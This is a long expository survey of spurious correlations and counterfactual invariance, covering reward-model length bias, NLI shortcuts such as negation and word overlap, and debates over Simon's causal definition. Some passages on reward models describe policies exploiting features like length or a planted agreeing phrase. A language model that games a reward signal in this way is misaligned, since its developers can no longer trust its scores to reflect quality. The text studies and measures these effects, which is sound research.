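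Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, used length as Z and the prompt with its answer as X. Because length has many values, they sorted the answers into 10, 20 or 30 bins by length and summed the MMD over every pair of bins. The unconditional version of their method compares all answers, while the conditional one compares chosen answers only with chosen answers and rejected only with rejected.

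They started from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and the Alpaca collection of prompts and answers. They trained 60 language models on penalised reward scores, varying the bins, the strength of the penalty and one other setting. They compared these with 56 models trained on ordinary scores, most of them with an explicit deduction for length. They scored each model against the version of Llama from which its reinforcement learning had begun, using the formula 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/comparisons. Models trained with either version of the penalty did better than those trained on ordinary scores, but Wang and colleagues show this only in graphs and don't quantify the difference. They also had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. With stronger penalties, shorter answers moved up the ranking. This suggests a weaker preference for length, but an invariant reward model would have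 no preference for short answers either.

Three other experiments have firmer numbers. In the first, Wang and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. They then drew 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with ordinary scores, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. They describe the phrase as sycophantic, but the user in their prompts has suggested the correct answer, so the phrase is true and the test is better evidence about planted phrases than about flattery.

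In the second, they filtered sets of customer and film reviews so that every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food, and measured how far the concept shifted the predicted sentiment. For price in restaurant reviews, the shift was 18.88 with ordinary scores, 6.86 with the unconditional penalty and 0.52 with the conditional one. For film reviews that mentioned music, though, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. In the third, with age, sex and race as Z, the conditional penalty lowered the average discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.084, and the unconditional one lowered it to 0.058.

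Wang and colleagues present the conditional version as a practical variant, but the theorem explains much of its success. They planted the phrase at a rate that depended on the label, and they filtered the reviews by label and concept. Independence given the label is the appropriate condition for both procedures, and the conditional penalty left the smaller shift for eight of the nine concepts.

A developer must name a feature before penalising it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that nobody can anticipate every feature a language model might exploit. Their method divides the reward model's internal representation into two parts, computes the score from one, and trains the other to contain no information about people's preferences. The average score for mathematical solutions then hardly varied with length.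 The ordinary reward models they tested gave higher scores to shorter versions of the same solutions, so deducting points for length would have made those models worse. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also avoid naming the feature in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Their method favours answers from which a decoder can reconstruct the prompt, but they had to limit this signal because a proper refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic.

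A reward model may score long answers highly because they are also more accurate or better organised, so it is worth checking that it has a preference for length before trying to remove one. A stress test would change only the length, but a language model asked to do the rewriting also tidies up. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a film review full of typing errors that begins "It wsa great to see". The aim was to test whether beginning a review with a vowel affected a reward model's score. Rewriting the opening as "Great to see" raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6, but only because the rewriter had also corrected the spelling. Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to "It was great to see", and compare the two rewrites. Both scored −5.6, so the vowel made no difference. When they applied the method to several leading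 reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

### Whether a longer answer can be a better one

The case for making reward models invariant to length depends on whether the quality of an answer is invariant to length. The recorded choices may well depend on it. Wang and colleagues' causal diagram has an arrow from length directly to the human label, because people may choose an answer for being long. By Eisenstein's definition, length would then be spurious only for some better standard of quality that the choices measure badly, not for the choices themselves. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say that "true" causality in their paper means "the user's belief about what is true".

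Changing an answer's length can also change its quality, depending on what someone adds or removes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested language models as judges on two sets of pairs, one in which the longer answer added only filler and another in which it was more complete. A good judge should prefer the longer answer only in the second set. Claude came closest, with a slight preference against the filler in the first set and a correct choice in 96% of pairs in the second. A word count does not distinguish between these two kinds of longer answer. Under the annotation guide for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), people rate an answer as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail".

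Experts have trouble separating them too. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. They then had the model write a new version of the worse document that was longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. Preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. This could mean that lawyers are impressed by length, or that the longer version contained more useful analysis. They acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the model wrote new documents instead of padding the old ones.

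Other evidence is mixed. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), people tended to prefer longer answers to clinical questions even when these were no better on measures of safety. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor but more after replies with concrete elaboration, though harder questions may have led to longer replies. Yet *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one.

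In Veitch and colleagues' terms, the association between length and quality is not purely spurious. Length limits how much an answer can explain, and the explanation affects its quality, like the detail in the helpful reviews. A reward model fully invariant to length would have to ignore everything in an answer that would have been different at another length, which could be nearly all of it. Fawkes and Evans prove, for models with discrete variables, that if Z affects every variable in the input, then apart from exceptional coincidences the only invariant predictors are those that give every input the same output. The penalty on length bins avoids this extreme only because independence is a weaker condition than invariance, and it will still push the scores of long and short answers together when the long ones are better.

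Quality is much more plausibly invariant to padding, and a developer can target padding by writing examples of it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes such training for any superficial feature that a reward model seems to favour. The method keeps the answer that people chose, rewrites the rejected answer to include the feature, and trains the reward model to still prefer the chosen answer. This avoids the gap between independence and invariance, but it assumes that people would still reject the rewritten answer.

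## The view that a label can depend on a spurious feature

Some of the best-known features that researchers call spurious do affect the label. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "not" in natural language inference, where deleting the word can turn a contradiction into an entailment. The label is therefore not counterfactually invariant to "not". A word that affects the label will usually predict it too, except in special cases such as the toy grammar with balanced negation. Joshi and colleagues still call "not" spurious because it doesn't determine the label without its context and a model may learn to act as if it did.

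### Two shortcuts in language inference

Two groups found that a model could often predict the label in an inference dataset from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier this way. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a model given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label in six of ten datasets.

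One shortcut was to treat a negation word as a sign of contradiction, and few training examples went against this pattern. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a training set of 206,175 MNLI examples, of which only 1,521 were entailments with a negation word. Gururangan and colleagues also retested three leading models on the SNLI examples that their simple classifier got wrong. The best scored 72.7% on these, compared with 86.5% on the whole test set.

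The other shortcut is word overlap. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the premise usually entails the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 MNLI training examples that fit this rule and 261 that break it. They then built HANS, a test with 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Half the pairs break the rule. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

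BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test. On the HANS pairs that test word overlap in its most general form, it got 95% of the entailed pairs right but only 16% of the non-entailed pairs. It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on entailed (75%) and non-entailed (77%) pairs, so they were probably not relying on word overlap.

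### Necessity and sufficiency

To describe such features, Joshi and colleagues borrow two measures from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let x be the value of a feature Xᵢ, y a label and c the rest of the text. The *probability of necessity* (PN) and the *probability of sufficiency* (PS) are

- PN(x, y | c) = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ x) ≠ y | Xᵢ = x, c, Y = y)
- PS(x, y | c) = P(Y(Xᵢ = x) = y | Xᵢ ≠ x, c, Y ≠ y)

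PN measures how often the label changes when a random alternative that fits the sentence replaces the feature in texts that have both the feature and the label. PS measures how often the label appears when the feature is inserted into texts that have neither. Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for the feature.

Joshi and colleagues define the *spuriousness* of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is the feature's probability of sufficiency. They call a spurious feature irrelevant if its probability of necessity (PN) is also low, and necessary if its PN is high.

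In the invented examples below, the premise always states that the person's cup is full and warm. When the name changes, it changes in the premise too.

| Hypothesis | Label | Label after adding or removing "not" | Label after changing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's cup is not full | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Anna's cup is not warm | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
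| Anna's cup is cold and not full | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Anna's cup is not empty | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Maria's cup is full | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Maria's cup is warm | Entailment | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Maria's cup is red | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Maria's cup is new | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

"Not" and "Anna" occur in the same four examples. Three of those are contradictions and none of the other four is, so the two words predict the label equally well and no count of words and labels could separate them. Their effects on the label are quite different:

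- Three contradictions contain "not", and removing it changes the label of two, so its PN for contradiction is 2/3.
- Four examples have neither "not" nor the label "contradiction", and adding "not" makes two of them contradictions, so its PS is 1/2.
- Changing the name never changes the label, so "Anna" has a PN and a PS of 0.

The name is therefore an irrelevant feature, like a director's name in a film review. "Not" matters in most of these sentences, but its effect depends on the word after it. "Not full" contradicts the premise, "not empty" follows from it, and "not red" does neither.

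Joshi and colleagues estimated PN for three inference features on a random sample of 20 examples. They used a language model, RoBERTa-large, to fill in replacement words, then labelled the new sentences themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for two exclamation marks they had planted in the data. Overlap scores highly because replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment. For example, "an actor paid the doctor" doesn't entail "a teacher paid the doctor". Twenty examples are too few to rank negation above overlap, but both clearly score higher than the exclamation marks.

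The formula for PS does not quite match their explanation, which says that a feature is non-spurious only if it is sufficient in any context. The formula leaves out texts that already have the label without the feature. If we drop the two neutral examples from the table, the PS of "not" rises to 1 and its spuriousness falls to 0, even though "not empty" is still an entailment. The same problem arises in one of their experiments, where a sequence of symbols has the label 1 if either its first two symbols match or it contains the symbol 2, but not both. Adding a 2 to any sequence that lacks one and has the label 0 produces the label 1, so PS is 1. By the formula the symbol isn't spurious, yet they use it to illustrate a necessary spurious feature. The share of all contexts in which inserting the feature gives the label would be closer to what they describe. For "not" and contradiction, that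 share is 5/8 in the full table.

### A genuine cause that a model overrates

The correlation between "not" and contradiction is causal by Simon's definition. A defender of that definition can say that the model is wrong to treat a partial cause as decisive. Joshi and colleagues nearly agree, writing that a dependence of this kind is "not spurious per se". Gururangan and colleagues likewise point out that artefacts "do not render any particular example incorrect", and that the problem is an uneven sample.

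This reply is right about the word, but part of the correlation has another source. In the table, contradiction is 75 percentage points more likely with "not" than without it (three examples of four, against none of four). If an editor put "not" into all eight hypotheses, five would be contradictions, and if the editor removed it from all eight, two would be. The effect of "not" is therefore 37.5 points, half of the observed difference. The other half comes from which sentences happened to contain the word. Crowd workers who negate a caption whenever they need a contradiction also make the correlation larger than the word's effect. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that both sources often occur together, and they compare the non-causal one to what Veitch and colleagues call a purely spurious association.

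Because there are two sources, a model can go wrong in two ways. It may rely too much on "not" because the training data exaggerate the word's effect, which rebalancing the data could correct. Or it may not have learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negation, in which case it needs more examples of those combinations.

### Testing for a feature that should matter

An invariance test, which checks that the prediction stays the same when a feature changes, is enough for an irrelevant feature such as a name. For "not" or word overlap, the prediction should change with the feature, so the tester has to hold the feature fixed and vary the rest of the sentence until the label changes. HANS does this for word overlap. But a model may then fail because the part that was varied is difficult, rather than because the model relies on the feature.

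Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MNLI's own high-overlap pairs, in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They trained both models on MNLI.

| Model | Non-entailed pairs in HANS | Non-entailed, high-overlap pairs in MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

Both models got more than 96% of the entailed pairs right in either set. BERT usually doesn't follow the overlap rule on MNLI, although its HANS results alone would suggest that it almost always does. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar grammar. The low HANS scores are therefore good evidence that the models misread such sentences, but weaker evidence of how much they rely on overlap in ordinary sentences.

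### Removing the feature from the model

One way to stop a model from using a feature is to erase it from the model's internal representation of the text. Joshi and colleagues used *iterative null-space projection*, which trains a linear classifier to detect the feature in the representation, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. They applied it to RoBERTa-large after training the model on MNLI samples in which the feature no longer predicted the label.

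After about 300 rounds, the classifier had become much worse at detecting word overlap, and the model's accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had also dropped sharply. Erasing the planted exclamation marks barely changed accuracy. (These results appear only in graphs.) Accuracy held up better when negation was erased, but eventually it fell suddenly too. Erasing a feature thus seems safe if the feature is irrelevant but harmful if it is necessary, because a model that can't tell whether "not" is present can't tell "full" from "not full".

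Joshi and colleagues also tested balancing, by selecting examples so that the labels were equally common in the group with the feature and the group without it. If the feature is irrelevant, a model trained on one group should do equally well on the other. This held for hypotheses with and without the exclamation marks. But a model trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. They suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may only require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. So balancing can remove a misleading correlation without teaching the model what it needs to know for the group it wasn't trained on.

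Balancing doesn't erase a necessary feature either. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a classifier could recover each feature from the model, with higher scores meaning easier recovery. Balancing reduced the score for the exclamation marks from 47.6 to 10.2 but left the score for overlap about the same, at 3.6 compared with 3.5. Two other methods, which give less weight to examples that the shortcut predicts correctly, produced scores of 42.9 and 48.5 for the exclamation marks. The contrast between the two kinds of feature therefore depends partly on the training method.

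Researchers can also find and manipulate representations of negation in more recent models. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) examined three models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and identified in each a single internal feature that strongly controlled whether a statement came out as affirmative or negative, with similar effects across four languages. An engineer could presumably suppress such a feature to stop a model from associating negation with contradiction, but only by interfering with how it processes negative sentences.

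### Adding examples that break the rule

McCoy and colleagues added data instead of erasing anything. They generated 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of the MNLI training set, and retrained BERT on the two sets combined. Its accuracy rose to 100% (to the nearest percentage point) in every HANS category, and from 84.1% to 84.4% on MNLI.

BERT could have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment and left some types of sentence out of the training data. BERT did well on several of the missing types, but when they left out entailed passives, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors", it got none of them right. The training data still contained many non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment. On non-entailed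 comparative sentences from another dataset, the added examples raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

If the feature is an irrelevant name, the new examples only need to repeat old sentences with other names and the same labels. If it is overlap or negation, they have to cover the combinations in which the feature leads to different labels. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) shows that generated examples can easily miss these combinations. When a language model rewrote MNLI pairs to supply extra training data, the first kind of rewrite lowered a classifier's accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%, while using six kinds raised it to 62.3%. Pairs with complete overlap and no entailment, which HANS tests, made up at most 2.1% of the rewrites that passed a quality check.

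Balancing on features that a model is known to use can also help. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa on balanced groups of MNLI examples, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points. BERT, but not RoBERTa, relied on several features associated with contradiction, so we can't infer from a feature's high PN in the task which models misuse it.

### Recent language models and the word "not"

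Word overlap still predicts the label in new inference datasets. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that guessed from overlap alone scored 56.95% before filtering and 39.66% on the hard version after filtering. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on inference pairs with less overlap, though those pairs also often had longer sentences.

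Recent models often fail to change their answer when a question is negated, which is the opposite of the mistake that worried researchers in 2018. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" The original answer is then always wrong, so the model should always change it. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%. The rate ranged from 28.9% to 62.6% across all eight models, and in the six open models it was lower when the model had been more confident of its first answer. Few people would ask such a question, so a model may sometimes take the "not" for a mistake. Even so, a model that keeps answering "Madrid" would pass a test of invariance to negation, which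 is why that test is wrong for a necessary feature.

Necessity and sufficiency also differ in how models use their inputs. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models to choose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features. They scored a feature's necessity by how often changing it changed the choice, and its sufficiency by how often the choice stayed the same when they hid the other 17. Each model also named the three features that had influenced it most. The rankings of those three by necessity and by sufficiency were only weakly correlated, at between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model. These scores describe the models' choices and do not show which features ought to matter. They also depend on the edits. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that changing a variable in a text always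 changes some of the wording too.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, come closest to training a model differently for the two kinds of feature. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the two answers should be the same, should differ or could do either. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a small Qwen model improved its answers overall but made them depend more on race and gender where these were irrelevant. A penalty on differences between the paired answers slowed this increase but did not prevent it. When they applied the penalty only to pairs that should get the same answer, the model's answers stayed as good on prompts where race or gender mattered.

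The method depends on sorting the prompts correctly. An experimenter can measure whether a model's answer changes with a person's gender, but not whether it should. Demir and colleagues accept that their labels include contestable moral judgements about when the answer should change, so they are releasing the pairs without their scoring rubrics.

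## Can data show that a correlation is spurious?

Most of the causal judgements in the examples so far relied on knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that needles don't cause storms or that a director's name doesn't change a reviewer's opinion. Simon claimed that data could replace much of this knowledge. If we know the time order of the variables, and their error terms are uncorrelated, then the correlations determine whether x affects y. His critics accept the algebra but ask whether the same data could fit another causal explanation, and how anyone could know that the error terms are uncorrelated.

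### Predicting the rain from the harvest

Suppose that x is rainfall and y is the wheat crop, both measured from their averages, and that

- x = u_x
- y = x + u_y

where the errors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The same measurements also satisfy

- y = v_y
- x = ½ y + v_x

with v_y = u_x + u_y and v_x = ½ u_x − ½ u_y. These errors are uncorrelated too, since E(v_x v_y) = ½ − ½ = 0. Rain affects the crop in one system and the crop affects rain in the other, yet no correlation between rain and crop could favour either.

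The philosopher Clark Glymour raised an objection of this kind to Simon's 1953 chapter in 1983. He constructed an equivalent system with the order reversed, for which Simon's procedure of changing one coefficient at a time gives the reverse answer. Cartwright printed Glymour's notes in a 1989 book and later gave the two-equation version. She doubted that Simon had meant his procedure to show which system is true, but agreed that it couldn't.

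This objection fails when the time order is known. The rain fell before the harvest, so we can rule out the system in which the crop affects the rain. Simon's 1954 paper assumes such an order, and Cartwright conceded that her example does not affect his argument. She then proposed another example that fits the time order, but Fennell checked the algebra and found that her two systems are consistent only if they are identical.

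Fennell also proved that no example of this kind can succeed if both systems contain the same variables. The earliest variable equals its own error term, so the two systems share that error. Their errors for the second variable can differ only by a multiple of the first error. Any multiple other than zero would make the second error correlate with the first, so both systems must have the same equation for the second variable. The same argument applies to each later variable in turn.

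### Leaving out the common cause

Cartwright objected more generally that, before any algebra, someone has to choose the variables and decide to read the equations causally. An equation's fit to the data does not determine either decision. Fennell's proof assumes that the variables stay the same, and Fennell built a successful counterexample by leaving out a variable.

Let z, u_x and u_y be uncorrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let

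- x = z + u_x
- y = z + u_y

Here x does not affect y. If each of the three sources is 1 or −1 with equal probability, there are eight equally likely cases.

| z | u_x | u_y | x | y | e = y − ½ x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
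| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

An observer who records only x and y can fit a line by *regression*, using the slope that minimizes the squared prediction errors. The slope is E(xy)/E(x²) = 1/2, so the fitted equation is y = ½ x + e. The *residual* e, the part of y that the line does not predict, is uncorrelated with x, as the table shows. If x also comes before y, the equation seems to meet both of Simon's conditions. The observer could then conclude that raising x by one unit raises y by half a unit, which is the kind of mistake Simon's method was supposed to prevent.

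The equation still predicts y well. In the two cases where x is 2, y averages 1, as predicted. But if an experimenter sets x to 2 in all eight cases, the values of y don't change, and they average 0. Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, points out that researchers who draw causal conclusions from a regression assume that these two averages would be equal.

His example uses invented cervical cancer rates of 100 per 100,000 among all women and 80 per 100,000 among those exposed to neither herpes nor chlamydia. These rates are consistent with two explanations. If the two infections cause the cancer, eliminating them should bring the overall rate down to 80. If they are only signs of exposure to another virus, as epidemiologists believed by then, eliminating them would leave the rate at about 100.

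### Residuals and omitted causes

Simon has a reply to Fennell's counterexample. His assumption concerns the causes that the model omits, not the residuals of a fitted line. Simon's error term is "the sum of the omitted variables", as Kenny put it in a letter to Judea Pearl (*Causality and the mystical error terms*, 2000).

In the eight cases, the omitted causes of x are z and u_x, and those of y are z and u_y. The sums of these two pairs have covariance E(z²) = 1, so Simon's condition does not hold and the cases do not contradict his claim. The residual, ½ z − ½ u_x + u_y, is not the same as the sum for y, and it includes u_x, which has no influence on y.

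A residual would be uncorrelated with x whatever the causes were. Call the fitted slope d, so that d = E(xy)/E(x²). Then

E(xe) = E(xy) − d E(x²) = 0

The zero comes from the way the slope was calculated and is no evidence about omitted causes.

The reply saves Simon's claim but leaves the observer unable to use it. Let c be the true effect of x on y and v_y the sum of the omitted causes, so that y = c x + v_y. Multiplying by x and averaging gives E(xy) = c E(x²) + E(x v_y), which in the example is

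1 = 2c + E(x v_y)

This is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of values satisfy it.

| Effect of x on y (c) | Covariance of x with the omitted causes | Result of raising x by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| −½ | 2 | y falls by ½ |
| 0 | 1 | y stays the same |
| ½ | 0 | y rises by ½ |
| 1 | −1 | y rises by 1 |

Every row fits the variances and the covariance equally well. The observer must know either the effect or the covariance with the omitted causes to calculate the other. More data would only make the estimates of E(xy) and E(x²) more precise.

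In the eight cases, the residual is uncorrelated with x but not independent of it. It ranges from −2 to 2 when x is 0, but is always 1 or −1 when x is 2 or −2. An observer who was sure that the omitted causes were independent of x, and that x could affect only the level of y, would reject the equation for this reason. But someone else could say that x affects how much y varies. If the three sources were normally distributed, the residual would be independent of x, and the data would no longer contain this evidence against the equation.

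### Are missing links safer to infer?

One way to block the counterexample is to assume that the model contains every common cause of its variables. Researchers who infer causal diagrams from data call this assumption *causal sufficiency*. Fennell points out that Simon can't easily make it. Simon's method deals with a suspicious correlation by adding a third variable, so he has no grounds for forbidding a fourth. Adding a fourth might show that one of the remaining links was also spurious.

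Fennell therefore tried a weaker claim, that the data might show when x does *not* affect y. Suppose that x does affect y, that a hidden variable w affects x, y and z, and that the observer's model includes z but omits w. The model can show no link from x to y only if its three error terms are uncorrelated. This sets three conditions, but the model has only two coefficients left to adjust, for the effects of z on x and on y, so it can't meet all three unless influences happen to cancel exactly. So a hidden cause can easily make an effect appear where there is none, but it can hide a real effect only by coincidence.

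Fennell eventually gave up this claim too. The model shows no effect of x on y only because it includes links from z to both, and those links may themselves be spurious. If we leave out z, x seems to affect y again. Adding earlier variables brings in more links that might be spurious, so Fennell concluded that missing links are no more secure than present ones.

This conclusion seems too pessimistic. Suppose that cold weather (w) makes roads icy (z) and makes people buy coats (x), and that icy roads cause accidents (y):

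- z = w + u_z
- x = w + u_x
- y = z + u_y

With unit variances and w unrecorded, Simon's formulas wrongly give an effect of ice on coat sales of ½, but correctly give an effect of coat sales on accidents of 0. Fennell's own count of conditions explains why the first error does not affect the second result, since a real effect of coat sales on accidents would nearly always have shown up in the data.

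A finding of no effect can also be wrong for other reasons. If z came after x, it could be a mediator, like the housework that kept married women from work. And in a finite sample, influences that nearly cancel look the same as no effect. Still, a partial correlation of zero is better evidence against an effect than a correlation is for one.

### No statistical test for confounding

Blalock's doubt that anyone can test whether all relevant variables are under control was part of a broader view of causal laws. In a passage that Denis and Legerski quote, he calls them "working assumptions of the scientist" and holds that nobody can demonstrate them, even by experiment. He considers the belief that anything like causal laws operates outside scientists' models only a "pious opinion".

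Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes a narrower argument that leaves room for experiments. He calls a concept associational if we can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal if we can't. He lists correlation, regression and conditional independence as associational, and confounding, intervention and spurious correlation as causal. A distribution describes how often values occur together under present conditions, and the laws of probability do not determine how it would change if someone intervened. Every causal conclusion therefore rests on at least one causal assumption that we cannot test with observational data.

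No statistical test can therefore detect confounding by itself. The common definition of a confounder that Pearl considers, a variable associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome, must be wrong because mediators also fit it. Housework, for example, is associated with both marriage and absence from work, but holding it constant removes the effect of marriage instead of correcting a bias. If associations alone could identify confounders, researchers could adjust for them and calculate causal effects from ordinary data without any causal assumptions.

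Larger samples don't remove the need for causal assumptions either. According to Pearl, Bayesian prior beliefs about statistical quantities usually matter less as data accumulate, but causal assumptions don't. For example, the assumption that a medical treatment does not change a patient's gender matters just as much in a large sample as in a small one.

Researchers are still looking for tests, but the tests need causal premises. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, propose a test for unmeasured confounding that uses causal diagrams, and they agree that an observational dataset alone cannot show whether confounding is absent. Programs that search for causal diagrams also rely on assumptions, such as *faithfulness*, which rules out influences that exactly cancel each other.

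Glymour helped to develop such a program, with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Freedman ran it on a survey of 1,766 American women that recorded their education, their age at the birth of their first child and their family background. He set the program to assume causal sufficiency, since otherwise its output was uninformative. With the figures that Spirtes and colleagues had used, the output was that growing up on a farm affected whether a woman grew up in the South, and that smoking before the age of 16 affected whether both her parents were at home when she was 14. Spirtes and colleagues had set the program to rule out any effect of smoking on family background, which excludes the result about parents but not the one about farms.

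Freedman grants that these programs do very well on simulated data, where the programmer has made the assumptions true. But he objects that they obtain causation by assuming it. The arrows that a program finds stand for whatever the arrows in the underlying diagram stand for, whether causes or mere associations.

Freedman still accepts that people can learn about causes from evidence other than controlled trials. He finds the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer compelling because it comes from many kinds of study, including comparisons of twins, animal experiments and measurements of how risk rises with dose. A hidden common cause that explained one of these results probably wouldn't explain the others. So an assumption that nobody can test in a given dataset may still have good support from other evidence.

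### Assigning the feature at random

Cartwright's maxim is "no causes in, no causes out", and her method shows what kind of causal knowledge would be enough. She looks for an *open back path*, a cause of x that is known to affect y only through x, if at all. In the eight cases, u_x is such a cause. Reading y = ½ x + e causally implies that u_x also affects y through e, since e contains −½ u_x. Anyone who knows that u_x does not affect y through e can reject that reading.

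The table confirms this. x averages 1 in the four cases where u_x is 1 and −1 in the four where u_x is −1, but y averages 0 in both groups. So changing x through u_x does not change the average of y. An observer who could record u_x would still need to know that it is unrelated to z and can affect y only through x.

If an experimenter sets x by tossing a coin, the toss is a cause of x that meets these conditions by design, and the covariance of x and y falls from 1 to 0. *Confounder Selection* (2022) explains that randomisation balances all the characteristics subjects had beforehand, observed or not, apart from chance differences. The experimenter doesn't have to list the common causes or assume that the list is complete, so Blalock's doubt about uncontrolled variables is much less serious here than in a survey.

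Such a trial is often easy to run for words in a text. Someone could take 2,000 restaurant reviews, toss a coin to decide whether each mentions pizza or sushi, and ask annotators who don't know about the coin toss to label the sentiment of the edited reviews. The experimenter can't reuse the old labels, because they were assigned before the edits and would be similar in both groups even if the dish affected how annotators label a review.

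If about half of the reviews in each group were positive, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points. The trial could then show that any average effect is small, but not that it is zero. It also could not rule out changes in individual reviews that cancel out, as in the example of the hidden coin and the storm. Reviews allow a closer check than storms do, because different annotators can label the two versions of the same review. If their labels disagree no more often than those of two annotators who read the same unedited text, there can be few changes that cancel out in the average.

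A trial that changes x does not test whether y affects x. To call the correlation spurious in Simon's sense, the researcher must rule that out too, either from the time order or with another experiment. The result also holds only for the change the experimenter made. For example, swapping an actor's name in a finished review tests a different claim from casting someone else in the film.

Social scientists often can't run the trial they would need. To test a model of the survey on women's education and first births, Freedman imagines an experimenter who assigns the women's fathers to jobs at random and forces some of the women to stay in school. Even then, the researcher would have to assume that the same equations describe women's free choices and their responses to force. A similar assumption is much easier to accept for annotators who read a review with the dish swapped, because they are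 doing almost the same job as those who labelled the originals.

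## Where Simon's definition and counterfactual invariance disagree

Under Simon's definition, a correlation is spurious only if neither the feature nor the label affects the other. Eisenstein's requires only that the feature not affect the label in any example. Both conditions hold when a common cause produces the whole correlation, as with the barometer and the storm, and neither holds when the feature affects the label through a mediator such as housework. The definitions disagree in other cases, most obviously when the label affects the feature.

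### A symptom of a disease

Suppose half of a population of 1,000 people have a disease. The disease gives 90% of them a rash, and 10% of the healthy people have the same rash for other reasons.

| | Rash | No rash |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 450 | 50 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 |

With X for the rash and Y for the disease, the causal model is

- Y := N_Y
- X := f_X(Y, N_X)

A doctor who sees the rash can raise the probability of disease from 0.5 to 0.9 (450 of 500). But if an experimenter gives everyone a rash by rubbing nettles on their arms, half of them are still sick:

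- P(sick | rash) = 0.9, but P(sick | do(rash)) = 0.5

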